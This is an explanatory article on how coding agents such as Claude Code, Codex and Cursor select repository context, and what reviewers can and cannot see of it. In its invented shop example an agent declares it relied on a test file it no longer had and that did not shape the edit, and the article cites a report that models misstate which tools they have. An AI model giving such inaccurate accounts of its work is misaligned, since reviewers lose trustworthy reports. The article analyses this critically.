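# How coding assistants select repository context and what that means for oversight

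## What a coding agent sees of a repository

A coding agent, also called a coding assistant, is a program that changes other software on request. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, such as a bug to fix or a feature to add, and the agent searches the project's files, reads some of them, edits a few, runs the tests and returns the result. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two well-known examples. The files are in a repository, the folder that holds a project's code, tests, documentation and configuration, along with their change history.

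Most large repositories are far too big for an agent to read in full, so it bases each change on only part of the repository. What the agent searches for, opens and later loses from its context affects the code it writes, but the person who approves that code usually sees none of this.

### The loop

A coding agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file on its own, so the software around it, which developers call the harness, does that. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages the context the model receives.

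The harness writes a prompt and sends it to the model. If the reply contains a tool call (a structured request, such as to run a command or read a file), the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for OpenAI's agent. The cycle ends when the model replies with a message for the user and without a tool call, which can happen after hundreds of tool calls.

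Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a short run in which a developer requests a fix for the failing tests in `auth.ts`. The model first runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads `auth.ts` and the matching test file, whose contents the harness returns. It edits `auth.ts`, reruns the tests, which pass, and finishes with a one-sentence message to the developer. The model chose to open the test file, which the developer had not named.

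The model's only information about the repository comes from its training and from what the harness has put into its prompt. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) likens the prompt to working memory and notes that models recall specific facts from training less reliably than they read them from the prompt.

A trajectory is the ordered record of a run. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a sequence that opens with the user's request and ends with the agent's closing message. For each round of the loop in between, it records what the agent wrote, which tools it called and with what arguments, and what those tools returned. Code review usually starts from the diff, which is much smaller and contains only the lines that the change adds and removes.

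### Why the whole repository does not go in

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can handle in one step, including both the prompt and the reply. Developers measure it in tokens, the word fragments into which a model splits text. In code, a token is about four characters. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for the company's recent models in Claude Code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page lists 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input.

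That is a lot of text, but well-known projects still exceed it. *Stratum* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) counted the tokens in six open-source repositories. Django, a framework for building websites, has 6.2 million. The machine-learning library scikit-learn has 4.8 million, the database Redis 4.7 million and the web framework Vue 1.5 million. Only the two small Python libraries, Flask at 270,000 and requests at 150,000, would fit.

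When a repository fits in the context window, loading all of it can work well. Sehgal and colleagues gave Claude Haiku, a small model, descriptions of eight real bugs in requests and Flask and asked it to name the file at fault. It succeeded in 14 of 16 trials with the entire repository in the prompt, but in only 6 of 24 when it had to search by keyword, with at most 16 rounds of tool use. Eight bugs in two small projects is thin evidence, but it suggests that searching can miss relevant information in the repository. However, the full prompt took about 164,000 tokens, which have to be sent again with every further call. More text can also make the output worse. *Deep Agentic Search* cites a code translation result in which correctness peaked with a few examples in the prompt and then fell as researchers added more, even though the window still had room.

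Most changes need only a small part of the repository. Sehgal and colleagues studied 752 bug fixes in Django, Flask and scikit-learn and found that the median fix edits two files. Those two files, together with every file that they import or that imports them, make up less than 10% of the project's Python code. For Django, that is 32 files and about 115,000 tokens, which fits easily in any current context window. The difficulty is identifying the right files, and import links are an imperfect guide. Of the pairs of Python files that developers changed together, 47% had no link at all, even through long chains of imports or matching test names. Import links also don't connect code to rules in written documents.

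### What enters the prompt, and when

The context window already contains a good deal of text before the agent looks at any code. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the first prompt to three parts: the system prompt (the harness maker's standing instructions to the model), then any skills and rules the user has configured, then the request. According to Bolin, Codex's first prompt has a few more parts: tool definitions and base instructions, then a description of what the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, then instructions gathered from the user's own files, then the working directory and type of shell, and finally the request.

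Anthropic's *Explore the context window* annotates a sample session in which about 7,850 tokens load before the developer types anything. The system prompt accounts for 4,200 of them and the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, for 1,800. The developer's request to fix a login bug adds only 45.

Everything after that enters the context because of something the agent did. In the same session, it reads four files, which adds 6,900 tokens. A search for one function name adds 600 and the test output adds 1,200. Two short rule files (670 tokens together) load automatically because the agent has opened files that match their patterns. Anthropic chose these numbers as representative and did not measure them in a real run, but they give a fair idea of the scale of a bug fix in which the agent reads four files from a repository that may contain thousands.

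When a session approaches the window's limit, the harness compacts it by replacing earlier messages and tool results with a summary. Some text never reaches the main window. An agent can hand part of a task to a subagent, a second run of the model with its own window, and get back only the subagent's final answer. In Anthropic's sample session, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns 420 tokens.

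### Six states of a piece of information

Saying that an agent "had" a file can therefore mean several different things, and an example helps to separate them. Take an invented online shop whose code includes a function, `charge(customer, amount)`, that bills customers in US dollars. A developer asks an agent to add a currency parameter so that customers can also pay in euros. To do this properly the agent needs four files, its needed context:

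- `charge.py` contains the function.
- `refunds.py` calls the function, with a negative amount, whenever the shop gives money back.
- `test_charge.py` tests it.
- `CONTRIBUTING.md`, a guide for people who work on the project, requires whole cents wherever the code stores money.

The request comes late in a long session. The agent searches for "charge" and gets a list of matching paths that includes the first three files. The guide is about money but doesn't mention charging, so it is not on the list. The agent opens `test_charge.py` to see how the function behaves. The window is now nearly full, so the harness compacts the session into a summary that includes the existence of the tests but not their text. The agent then opens `charge.py`, makes the edit, runs the tests, sees them pass, and reports that it based the change on `charge.py` and `test_charge.py`.

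All four files were *available*, meaning that the agent's tools could have opened them. Availability is very broad, and Anthropic's Claude Code guide lists every file in the project folder, the recent commit history and whatever a shell command can reach. Anthropic also writes there that Claude "sees your whole project", though this means only that Claude is able to look. The contribution guide never gets beyond this first state.

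A file is *shown* when a pointer to it enters the window without its contents, typically as a path in a list of results. It is *read* when its text enters the model's input. `refunds.py` is shown but not read. Some searches print only paths, while others also print the matching lines. *RepoMirage* (2026), a study of how agents explore repositories, counts a file as accessed only if a command exposed its contents to the agent, which includes searches that print matching text. This rule is generous, since one printed line can be enough to count the whole file. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026), a test of how well agents and search tools find the files a task needs, reports that the median needed file has 515 lines, while the median stretch of relevant evidence is 27 lines, about 5% of the file it sits in. It is therefore safer to ask which lines an agent read than which files.

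Next, the text may or may not be *still in the window* when the agent writes its edit. The test file, for example, no longer is. Anthropic explains that after compaction, Claude can still refer to its earlier work but no longer has the exact code it read. Outsiders cannot check what survived compaction in Codex, because part of the compacted record is encrypted. Subagents produce a similar gap, because one may read a file closely while the agent that writes the edit never has the code in its window.

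A piece of information is *influential* if the change would have been different, or less likely, without it. `charge.py` trivially qualifies because the agent rewrote its lines. Influence is hard to establish from a single run, which doesn't show what would have happened without the information. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) uses a workable proxy, which is to find where each distinctive name or number in an edit first appeared in the session, whether in the output of a command that ran code, in the output of a read, or somewhere else. A rare identifier that first appeared in a file read is decent evidence that the read mattered. But the model might have guessed the name without the read, and a rule about whole cents could change an edit without leaving any distinctive name behind. A file can also be influential without being in the window at the end, since it can shape a plan that the summary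 carries forward. The shop example assumes that the edit would have been the same without the test file.

Finally, context is *declared* when the agent says it relied on it. *ContextBench* (2026), a benchmark for how agents retrieve code, logs every stretch of code an agent inspects and requires the agent to state, before submitting, which code it considers essential to the change. The two lists can differ because the second is the agent's own judgment. In the shop example, the agent declares a test file even though it no longer had the file's text and we assume the file made no difference.

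| File | Available | Shown | Read | In the window at the edit | Influential | Declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `charge.py` | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `test_charge.py` | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| `refunds.py` | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| `CONTRIBUTING.md` | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

### What the reviewer gets

The agent's change to the shop comes to five lines:

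```
-def charge(customer, amount):
-    record(customer, amount, "USD")
+def charge(customer, amount, currency="USD"):
+    amount = amount * rate("USD", currency)
+    record(customer, amount, currency)
```

The change looks reasonable, and the tests pass because they all use dollars. At a rate of 0.92, the code now records an item priced at 1,999 US cents as 1,839.08 euro cents, which the guide forbids. `refunds.py` still calls the function without a currency, so a customer who paid in euros gets a refund in dollars.

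A reviewer who knows the project well might catch both problems, but the diff doesn't show what the agent had seen when it wrote those lines. Luo and colleagues note that the diff reveals little about how the code was developed. Even a developer who watched the whole session would have seen little more, because Claude Code's terminal shows each file read as a single line with the file's name, without the contents. The agent may have read the refund module and wrongly concluded that it needed no change, which would be a mistake in reasoning, or it may never have opened the file, which would be a gap in what it saw. Either could have produced the same five lines.

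## How agents search a repository

The agent in the shop example missed `refunds.py` and `CONTRIBUTING.md` partly because of how it searched. A coding agent can match text, compare numerical representations of meaning, consult a stored map of the program, or run a series of searches in which the model picks each query after seeing the previous results. Many products combine these methods.

### Matching text

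Lexical search finds every place where a word or pattern occurs. Many agents use ripgrep, a faster successor to the classic tool grep, which scans the files in a folder and prints the matching lines with their paths. In the shop, a search for `charge(` prints the definition in `charge.py`, the call in `refunds.py` and the calls in `test_charge.py`. The search reads the files as they are now, so it also prints a caller added a second ago.

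A search for plain `charge` also returns `recharge`, `surcharge` and any comment about something being free of charge. Sorting these out takes the agent some effort, but they at least appear in the results, while a relevant line that doesn't match the search term never does. For example, if the contribution guide contains the rule "store money as whole cents", a search for "charge" or "currency" won't find it. A search for "money" or "cents" would, but the agent has little reason to try those words without some sign that such a rule exists.

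Scanning every file also takes time. ZenML's *Fast Regex Search Indexing for AI Agent Tool Performance* summarises work at Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own agent. Some ripgrep searches there took over 15 seconds in large monorepos (single repositories that hold many projects). Cursor's replacement, Instant Grep, keeps an index of n-grams, which are short runs of characters. To find `charge(`, it looks up which files contain runs that any match must include, such as `char` and `rge(`, and searches only those files.

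Indexed search should return the same matches as grep if the index works, but in mid-2026 Cursor's index sometimes failed. On Cursor's forum, a user called potrebic reported in *Index Repositories for Instant Grep is broken* that the agent could no longer find a single word in the codebase. Cursor staff confirmed a known bug in which the indexed search could return nothing and fail to fall back to a direct search. An agent that trusts an empty result will conclude that the code doesn't exist.

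### Comparing meanings

Embedding search, which vendors usually call semantic search, looks for code by what it is about. An embedding model converts a piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. A common measure of how close a query q is to a piece of code d is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

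`similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)`

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated.

Cursor used this method until July 2026. *Semantic & agentic search*, a Cursor documentation page from earlier that year, explains the steps. The editor split the code into chunks, such as functions and classes, used a model to convert each chunk into a vector, and stored the vectors in a database. The same model converted the agent's query into a vector, and the database found the nearest stored ones. Simon Willison (2025), a developer, quotes an earlier description from Cursor's security page, in which the database returns a file path and line range, and the editor reads those lines from the user's disk.

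In Cursor's example, the question "where do we handle authentication?" can lead to a file called `middleware/session.ts` even if the word "authentication" appears nowhere in it. In the shop, a query about giving customers their money back would probably find `refunds.py`. A query about amounts in different currencies might also find the guide's paragraph on whole cents, which a search for "charge" can't find.

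However, embedding search is a poor way to find every caller of a function. It returns a limited number of the closest chunks, so if 14 places call `charge` and the tool returns ten results, at least four are missing. Code that is irrelevant to the change can also take up some of those results. For example, a function that charges for gift wrapping may have a vector closer to the query than the refund code does.

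An index is also a copy of the code, so it goes out of date when the code changes. Cursor used a Merkle tree to avoid reprocessing the whole repository. Cursor computes a hash, or short fingerprint, for each file, then one for each folder from the hashes of its contents, up to a single hash for the repository. If a developer edits `refunds.py`, only the hashes of that file, the folders above it and the repository change. The editor and the server compare their top hashes and, if these differ, follow the mismatched hashes down to the changed files. The editor then uploads only those files (Engineer's Codex, *How Cursor Indexes Codebases Fast*).

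The same technique lets colleagues share an index. The Decoder's *Cursor slashes codebase indexing from four hours to 21 seconds* reports that copies of a codebase within a team are 92% identical on average, so a new user can start from a colleague's index and update the parts that differ. The headline times are for the slowest 1% of repositories. The median wait fell from about eight seconds to half a second, according to turbopuffer, which supplied Cursor's vector database.

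Cursor's index checked for changed files every five minutes. That is fine for a person who asks an occasional question, but an agent can make dozens of edits between checks. If it moves the refund code into a new file and then searches by meaning, the index still points to the old file. An edit near the top of a file could also shift the lines below it, so the stored line range no longer covers the right function.

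### Following the program's structure

A structural index records how the parts of a program refer to each other. In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) describe one they built for SuperCoder, a coding agent from their company, SuperAGI. A parser called tree-sitter first turns each file into a syntax tree, a nested outline that labels each function definition, parameter and call. Another program then extracts the definitions, references and calls from these trees. The calls form a graph in which each function is a point and each call is an arrow from the caller to the function it calls.

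In the shop, arrows lead to `charge` from the refund code and from the tests. An agent that asks for the callers of `charge` gets both, with their paths, but not `surcharge`. This is very useful when changing a function's parameters, because every caller may need an update. But no arrow connects `charge` to a contribution guide written in English. The graph can also miss calls that the program assembles only while running, for example when it reads a function's name from a configuration file. And Sehgal and colleagues found that files developers change together often have no import link between them, so an agent can't rely on structure alone.

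Aider, an open-source agent, instead uses structure to build a ranked map of the repository, which it puts into the prompt so the model has an overview before it searches. Aider ranks files with PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed for web pages. Each reference from one file to a name defined in another counts as a link, and a file ranks higher if many files link to it, especially if those files rank high themselves. In the shop example, `charge.py` would rank above `refunds.py` because both the refund code and the tests refer to it. The model sees many files in the map without reading them, and the map takes up room in every prompt. Bhola and colleagues dropped Aider from their experiment because it rebuilds the full prompt, including the map, on every turn, which raises the cost because the model provider can't reuse its earlier processing.

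### Searching in several steps

In agentic search, the model searches, reads the results, checks whether anything is still missing, and searches again. It can use any of the methods above. In the talk *RAG is dead, right??*, Rogut (2026), an engineer at turbopuffer, argues that feedback is the important part, since each result changes what the agent looks for next.

An agent using only grep could find all four files in the shop this way. It searches for `charge(` and notices that `refunds.py` passes a negative amount. It opens the file to find out why, and learns that refunds depend on the stored payment record. It then searches for the code that writes those records, where a comment refers to the rule about whole cents in `CONTRIBUTING.md`. No single query would have found the guide, but each step gave the agent a term to use in the next. The weakness of this method is that the model also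 decides when to stop, and in the original example it stopped after one search.

Agentic search is slow, too. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini*, report that agents at their company, Cognition, often spent more than 60% of their first turn retrieving context. A typical search takes 10 to 20 sequential rounds and can leave tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens in the context window.

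Cognition hands the search to a subagent that runs on a small model trained only for this job. The model, SWE-grep, can make up to eight tool calls at once. It has three rounds to explore and a fourth to return a list of files and line ranges. Pan and colleagues chose a list over a written summary because a fast model's summary can contain wrong conclusions that mislead the main agent, and because a list is easy to grade against a known answer, which made reinforcement learning possible. Cursor's Explore subagent runs many searches in its own context window and gives the main agent a summary instead, according to *Search*, Cursor's current documentation page.

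The grading formula has consequences for what SWE-grep finds. It combines precision P, the share of returned code that was needed, with recall R, the share of needed code that was returned:

`F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)`, with β = 0.5

A β below 1 gives precision more weight than recall. Suppose a subagent working on the shop returns only `charge.py` and `test_charge.py`, two of the four files needed. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5, and its score is 0.83. If it returns all four along with four irrelevant files, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1, and its score is 0.56. The first answer scores higher even though it leaves out the refund code and the guide.

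Pan and colleagues justify this weighting with their finding that irrelevant text hurt the main agent more than missing text did, since the agent can usually find what it lacks with a few more searches. That argument works when the agent notices that something is missing. But in the shop, all the tests pass, so nothing would prompt another search.

### What products use now

Cursor, one of the best-known advocates of embedding search, dropped the method in the summer of 2026. It removed semantic search from its documentation's list of agent capabilities on July 8, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a third-party log of changes to the documentation. Replying to Alphayellowcat's forum post *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, Cursor staff said that models had become so good at using grep that the separate semantic search "was rapidly no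 longer helping in a meaningful way", but they gave no measurements. Searches now run on the developer's machine, and Cursor no longer computes embeddings of customers' code for search.

Another user in that thread objected that grep needs a word to start from. Someone who asks where the code handles shipping updates may not know that the relevant class is called `ShippedProcessor`, and inconsistent naming makes guessing harder. Staff replied that the agent tries several candidate words in parallel, then lists directories and reads files to narrow things down.

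Other companies did the opposite in the same year. In March, GitHub gave its Copilot coding agent an embedding search tool, which the agent uses when it doesn't know the exact name to look for, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search*. In July, the data company Snowflake added a similar tool to its coding agent, according to Snowflake's *CoCo Desktop* (2026).

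Claude Code relies on agentic search through ordinary files. Rogut cites its creator, Boris Cherny, as saying that early versions used a local vector database but agentic search worked better. Vaughan writes in *CORE-Bench and the Code Retrieval Gap*, a post on a personal blog about Codex, that Codex also has no built-in embedding index and searches with ripgrep through its shell.

These designs can change without any action by the developer. In a forum thread from July 2026, *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?*, a Cursor user reported that the settings page showed the codebase as "100% indexed" while the agent used only grep and file reads. Staff replied that the company decides which tools the agent gets and that the set changes over time. They also advised against asking the model which tools it has, because models often list the wrong ones. The tool calls in an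 agent's trajectory are therefore more reliable evidence of how it searched than the settings page or the agent's own account.

Search tools also skip some files on purpose. A repository's `.gitignore` file lists what git should not track, typically build output, downloaded libraries and files with passwords. By default, ripgrep skips those files and hidden files, whose names start with a dot. Cursor's index contains only files that git tracks. Developers can block the agent from more files with a `.cursorignore` file.

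These rules save time and protect secrets, but they can hide relevant code. If the shop's build generates a file that also calls `charge`, and git ignores that file, a default search will miss the call. The exclusions are not always obvious. Cursor user JuroOravec found that the built-in grep tool could leave out folders that ripgrep found from the terminal. Cursor's old index listed every file it covered, and one developer in the forum thread had used that list to check that the ignore rules weren't hiding anything important. Cursor no longer produces the list, although its file explorer still marks ignored files.

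### Switching an index on and off

Most comparisons of search methods compare whole products, so a difference in results could come from the prompts or tools as well as the search. Bhola and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in June 2026. They tested SuperCoder on 91 programming tasks from two public benchmarks, with and without its index tools, and kept everything else the same. They also tested OpenCode, an open-source agent that searches with ripgrep. All three setups used Claude Opus 4.7 and attempted each task three times.

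The index combines embeddings, a call graph, and a lexical index that ranks results by how often they contain the query's words and how rare those words are. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of structure from that of embeddings. Without the index, SuperCoder still had grep and could open any file.

| | SuperCoder, index on | SuperCoder, index off | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks resolved | 50.4% | 41.9% | 45.3% |
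| At least one needed file in the first five | 84.5% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Share of needed files in the first five | 61.1% | 33.0% | 60.1% |
| Average turns per run | 28.3 | 36.2 | 36.0 |
| Cost per resolved task | $2.30 | $2.84 | $2.92 |

Here a file is "needed" if the developers' real fix changed it. The gain in resolved tasks from switching the index on is statistically significant (p = 0.003) and would remain so after correcting for the ten comparisons that Bhola and colleagues made. The lead over OpenCode is not statistically significant (p = 0.087).

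The second comparison matters more for someone choosing between an index and grep. OpenCode and SuperCoder without its index both search with grep and use the same model, but OpenCode got a needed file into its first five files 75.3% of the time, against 44.3% for SuperCoder. SuperCoder treats the index as a main tool, and its prompts stayed the same when the index was off, so without it SuperCoder may simply be a weak grep agent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that removing the index harms SuperCoder, but much weaker evidence that an index beats a harness that uses grep well.

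Better search led to a fairly small gain in resolved tasks. The index raised the rate of finding a needed file early by 40 percentage points, but the rate of resolved tasks by only eight or nine. On the Python tasks, the rate of finding a needed file early rose from 42.4% to 82.9%, while the share of resolved tasks rose only from 45.5% to 47.6%. The agent may find the same files later in the run even without the index, or it may find them and still write the wrong fix.

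The localization figures, which are for the first five files, depend on what counts as finding a file. The index answers each query with a ranked list of results, which Bhola and colleagues treat as pointers. They count a file only if its path also appears elsewhere in the run, for example because the agent read the file, edited it, or searched for it by name. Otherwise, the index would get credit for every file it listed, even those the agent ignored.

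The rule addresses a sensible concern, but it doesn't quite separate files that an agent was shown from files that it read. It doesn't count files that appear only in index results, even though each result includes a snippet of code, so the agent has read part of the file. It does count paths that merely appear in grep's output, so a long grep listing could fill the first five places with files that the agent never opened. This may make the grep-based setups look worse at finding files than they were, but it doesn't affect the figures for resolved tasks.

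Bhola and colleagues tested their own company's product, which is a reason for some caution. However, they published their results database and a list of the 26 runs they excluded, with the reason for each.

### Embeddings against grep

Cursor published the most favourable figures for embedding search in November 2025, when it announced in *Improving agent with semantic search* that the method made its agent 12.5% more accurate. According to ZenML's *Enhancing AI Coding Agent Performance with Custom Semantic Search* (2025), Cursor tested each model on an internal set of questions about codebases with known answers, once with grep and similar tools and once with embedding search added. Accuracy rose for every model, by between 6.5% and 23.5%. These are relative gains, and as ZenML points out, Cursor didn't disclose the starting accuracy. A 12.5% gain could mean a rise from 40% to 45% or from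 80% to 90%.

Cursor also ran an A/B test, in which some users got an agent with embedding search and others got the same model without it. The effects were much smaller. Users kept 0.3% more of the agent's code when it had embedding search, and 2.6% more in codebases with at least 1,000 files. Without embedding search, they sent 2.2% more follow-up requests that showed dissatisfaction. Cursor attributed the smaller effects to the A/B test covering all requests, many of which need no search. ZenML notes that the company gave no sample sizes or significance levels.

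GitHub saw an even smaller effect when it added embedding search to its Copilot coding agent. Tasks took 2% less time, and the quality of the work didn't change.

People who favour grep often cite *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026). The study used 116 questions about long chat conversations, such as when a user had mentioned something. Some summaries wrongly present it as a test of code search, possibly because the harnesses included Claude Code and Codex. When search results went straight into the prompt, grep gave more accurate answers than embedding search in every pairing of model and harness. Sen and colleagues limit their conclusion to this kind of question.

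### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between tasks. A question like "how does our app handle failed payments?" may share no words with the code that answers it, which favours embeddings. A bug report often contains an error message or function name that grep can find at once. *Benchmarking semantic code retrieval on Claude Code* (Rogut, 2026) reports both patterns in a test of Claude Code with an embedding search tool on 50 tasks. Embeddings helped when several files did related things under different names. Grep did better when an early search found a good identifier and the agent could follow the imports from there.

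Embedding models also perform much worse on requests for changes than on the tests developers usually use to compare them. *CORE-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this at three levels. The first is traditional code search, such as matching a description to a single function. In the second, the model must find the pieces of code that developers changed in response to a real bug report or feature request, about ten per request on average. In the third, it must find the surrounding code, tests and documents that help with the change.

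The score, NDCG@10, covers the first ten results and weights relevant ones more heavily near the top. A relevant result at position i adds 1/log₂(i + 1), so first place adds 1 and third place adds 0.5. Dividing the total by the best possible total gives the score. One of the strongest general models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, scored 71.7 out of 100 on traditional code search, 20.3 on finding the code to change and 34.4 on finding the surrounding context. Its top 100 results contained only 41.5% of that context.

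Zhang and colleagues then trained the same model on past changes from other repositories, which raised the second score to 32.8 and the third to 50.2. The kind of training matters. After the same training, a model less than a tenth of the size scored 26.5 on finding the code to change, higher than the larger model scored without it.

CORE-Bench's main results compare embedding models only with each other, so they don't make a case for grep, although the benchmark is sometimes read that way. It also scores a single lookup, whereas an agent can look at poor results and try again. The labels for surrounding context are also biased. To collect them, Zhang and colleagues had an agent explore with commands such as grep, then asked language models which of the code it had viewed was relevant. Useful code that the agent never viewed could easily be missing from the labels.

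Repository size also seems to matter. Cursor's gain in retained code was far larger in codebases with 1,000 files or more. When a user with a 250-file project asked about the missing semantic search, staff replied that grep and file reads are often faster and more accurate at that size. In a small project, searching for a few likely words will usually find most of the relevant code.

Studies also measure success differently. In Rogut's test, about 65% of the files that standard Claude Code read were ones human annotators had marked as needed. With embedding search and a limit of 50 lines per read, the figure rose to 87%, though the limit alone accounted for a good part of the gain. But standard Claude Code found the largest share of the needed files because it read so widely. The same results could therefore support a vendor's claim that embedding search made the agent more precise and a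 critic's claim that it didn't help the agent find more of the needed files.

The benefit of embedding search also depends on the model. *RepoNav* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in the same simple agent on 560 Python tasks, first with only a shell and then with embedding search as well. A run succeeded if the agent's top five files included every file that the real fix had changed. The average success rate rose only from 73.3% to 75.3%, and two of the weaker models accounted for all of the gain. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 58.9% to 68.0% and GPT-OSS-120B from 70.5% to 75.9%. The other five barely changed on average, and the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash, fell from 83.6% to 82.3%.

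The strong models could still improve, mostly at choosing the right function once they had found the right file. When agents named the wrong function, they had already found the right file in 44% to 58% of cases. Chai and colleagues grouped the search tool's results by file and added a short outline of what else each file contained. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's success at naming the right functions from 62.3% to 68.9%, without changing the embeddings.

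Training also affects how much a model benefits from a search tool. In Cursor's tests, embedding search helped the company's own model, Composer, the most (a 23.5% gain) and GPT-5 the least (6.5%). Composer had an advantage because, according to turbopuffer, Cursor had trained it with embedding search among its tools. By July 2026, Cursor staff were describing a newer version, Composer 2.5, as tuned for grep and file reads.

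## How much of the needed code agents find

To measure how much of the needed code an agent finds, researchers first have to decide which code it needed. Most of the comparisons of search methods above counted a file as needed if the developers' real fix changed it. This definition is easy to apply, but it leaves out everything a developer has to read without changing. In the shop, a correct change would edit `charge.py` and `refunds.py` and probably add a euro test to `test_charge.py`. It wouldn't edit the contribution guide, the only place that states the rule about whole cents.

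Three benchmarks from 2026 use broader definitions. Each has a headline figure of around two thirds, but they differ in what they count as needed and as found.

### Three definitions of "needed"

*ContextBench*, from February 2026, starts from a correct patch for each task. Experienced developers traced outwards from the lines the patch changes, through the functions they call, the classes they inherit from and the data that flows into them. They marked the code someone would need to write the fix and tried to keep the set small, which took about 40 minutes per task. To check a set, the researchers gave GPT-5 only the marked code and five attempts at the fix. If any attempt passed the project's tests, the set counted as sufficient, and a second developer removed anything redundant. If all five failed, up to two more developers marked the code from scratch and the three agreed on a final version,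 so some sets may rest on that agreement alone.

*SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) defines needed code by what successful agents read. For each issue, the researchers collected at least two runs whose fixes passed the tests, by models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and kept the lines that all the runs had read. A language model then added lines that only some runs had read but that seemed essential, and the researchers checked the result by hand. On average, the needed code for an issue spans 4.3 files, while the developers' own fix changes 1.4.

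Agent Retrieval Bench (Qin and Xie, July) defines a needed file as one that the agent should read next at its current point in a task. The agent may have to find the tests for a code change, the other files that a reviewer's comment concerns, the source file behind a failing test, or the further files that an edit affects. The correct answers come mostly from what the project's developers went on to change. Files that the agent already has don't count, so if the task starts from an edit to `charge.py`, returning `charge.py` earns no credit.

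These definitions pick out different files in the shop. Suppose that two agents got their changes past the existing dollar tests after reading only `charge.py` and `test_charge.py`, and that the developers' correct fix edits both of those files and `refunds.py`. The needed files would then probably be:

| File | Changed by the correct fix | *ContextBench* | *SWE-Explore* | Agent Retrieval Bench |
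|---|---|---|---|---|
| `charge.py` | yes | yes | yes | no (already given) |
| `refunds.py` | yes | yes | no | yes |
| `test_charge.py` | yes | perhaps | yes | yes |
| `CONTRIBUTING.md` | no | no | no | no |

`refunds.py` is missing from the third column because a run counts as successful if it passes the tests. If the tests don't cover refunds, agents can succeed without reading the refund code, and the benchmark won't count that code as needed. The guide is missing from every column because it contains no code to trace, neither successful agent read it, and the fix doesn't change it.

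### Recall, precision and F1

Whatever the definition, the benchmarks score agents by recall and precision, the two measures behind SWE-grep's training score. F1 combines them with equal weight (β = 1):

```
recall    = needed items found / all needed items
precision = needed items found / all items found
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Suppose the agent in the shop reads `charge.py`, `refunds.py`, `test_charge.py` and two irrelevant files, one about surcharges and one about gift wrapping. It needed four files and read three of them, so its recall is 3/4 = 0.75. Three of the five files it read were needed, so its precision is 3/5 = 0.60. F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67.

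An agent with a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.75 would get the same F1, although it missed more of what it needed. Al Awad and Ivanov (2026) argue in *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization* that which score to prefer depends on how the files are used afterwards. If the list is a starting point and the main agent can still search, coverage of the needed files is the useful measure. If the main agent can see only the files on the list, F1 and exact matches are more informative.

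Average recall also doesn't show how rarely an agent finds every needed file. *Scrouting* (2026) reports on a small model that looks for relevant files in a repository before a coding agent gets the task. Over 266 tasks, the model found an average of 57% of the needed files, with 82% precision, but it found all of them in only 25% of tasks. The 25% matters more for a change like the one in the shop, where one forgotten caller is enough to cause a bug.

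### What agents say they used

*ContextBench* has 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. The researchers favoured difficult tasks, those that few agents had solved and whose fixes were spread over distant files. They tested four models from 2025 on 500 of the tasks, all in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness in which the model acts by running shell commands.

| Model | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Drop | Tasks resolved |
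|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 36.4% |

The paper's results don't support its conclusion that models consistently favour recall over precision. For files, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 has higher recall than precision. For lines, GPT-5 does too, but Devstral 2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have higher precision for both files and lines.

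The recall and precision scores also cover only the code that each agent lists before it submits its patch, which is narrower than what the agent read. The instructions for this list exclude tests and documentation, so an agent can't declare a test or contribution guide that it relied on.

The "drop" column compares the list with the log of what the agent looked at during the run:

`drop = 1 − (needed code declared / needed code seen)`

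A drop of 0.44 means that the agent didn't declare 44% of the needed code it had seen. *ContextBench* describes this code as unused in the final patch, but the formula can't show that, because undeclared code can still influence a patch.

The drop may explain much of the gap between the models. If the figures refer to lines, dividing the declared recall by the share that the agent kept gives a rough estimate of how much needed code it had seen. The result is about 0.74 for GPT-5 (0.61 / 0.82) and about 0.71 for Devstral 2 (0.40 / 0.56). Devstral 2 might then have seen nearly as much of the needed code as GPT-5 but listed far less of it.

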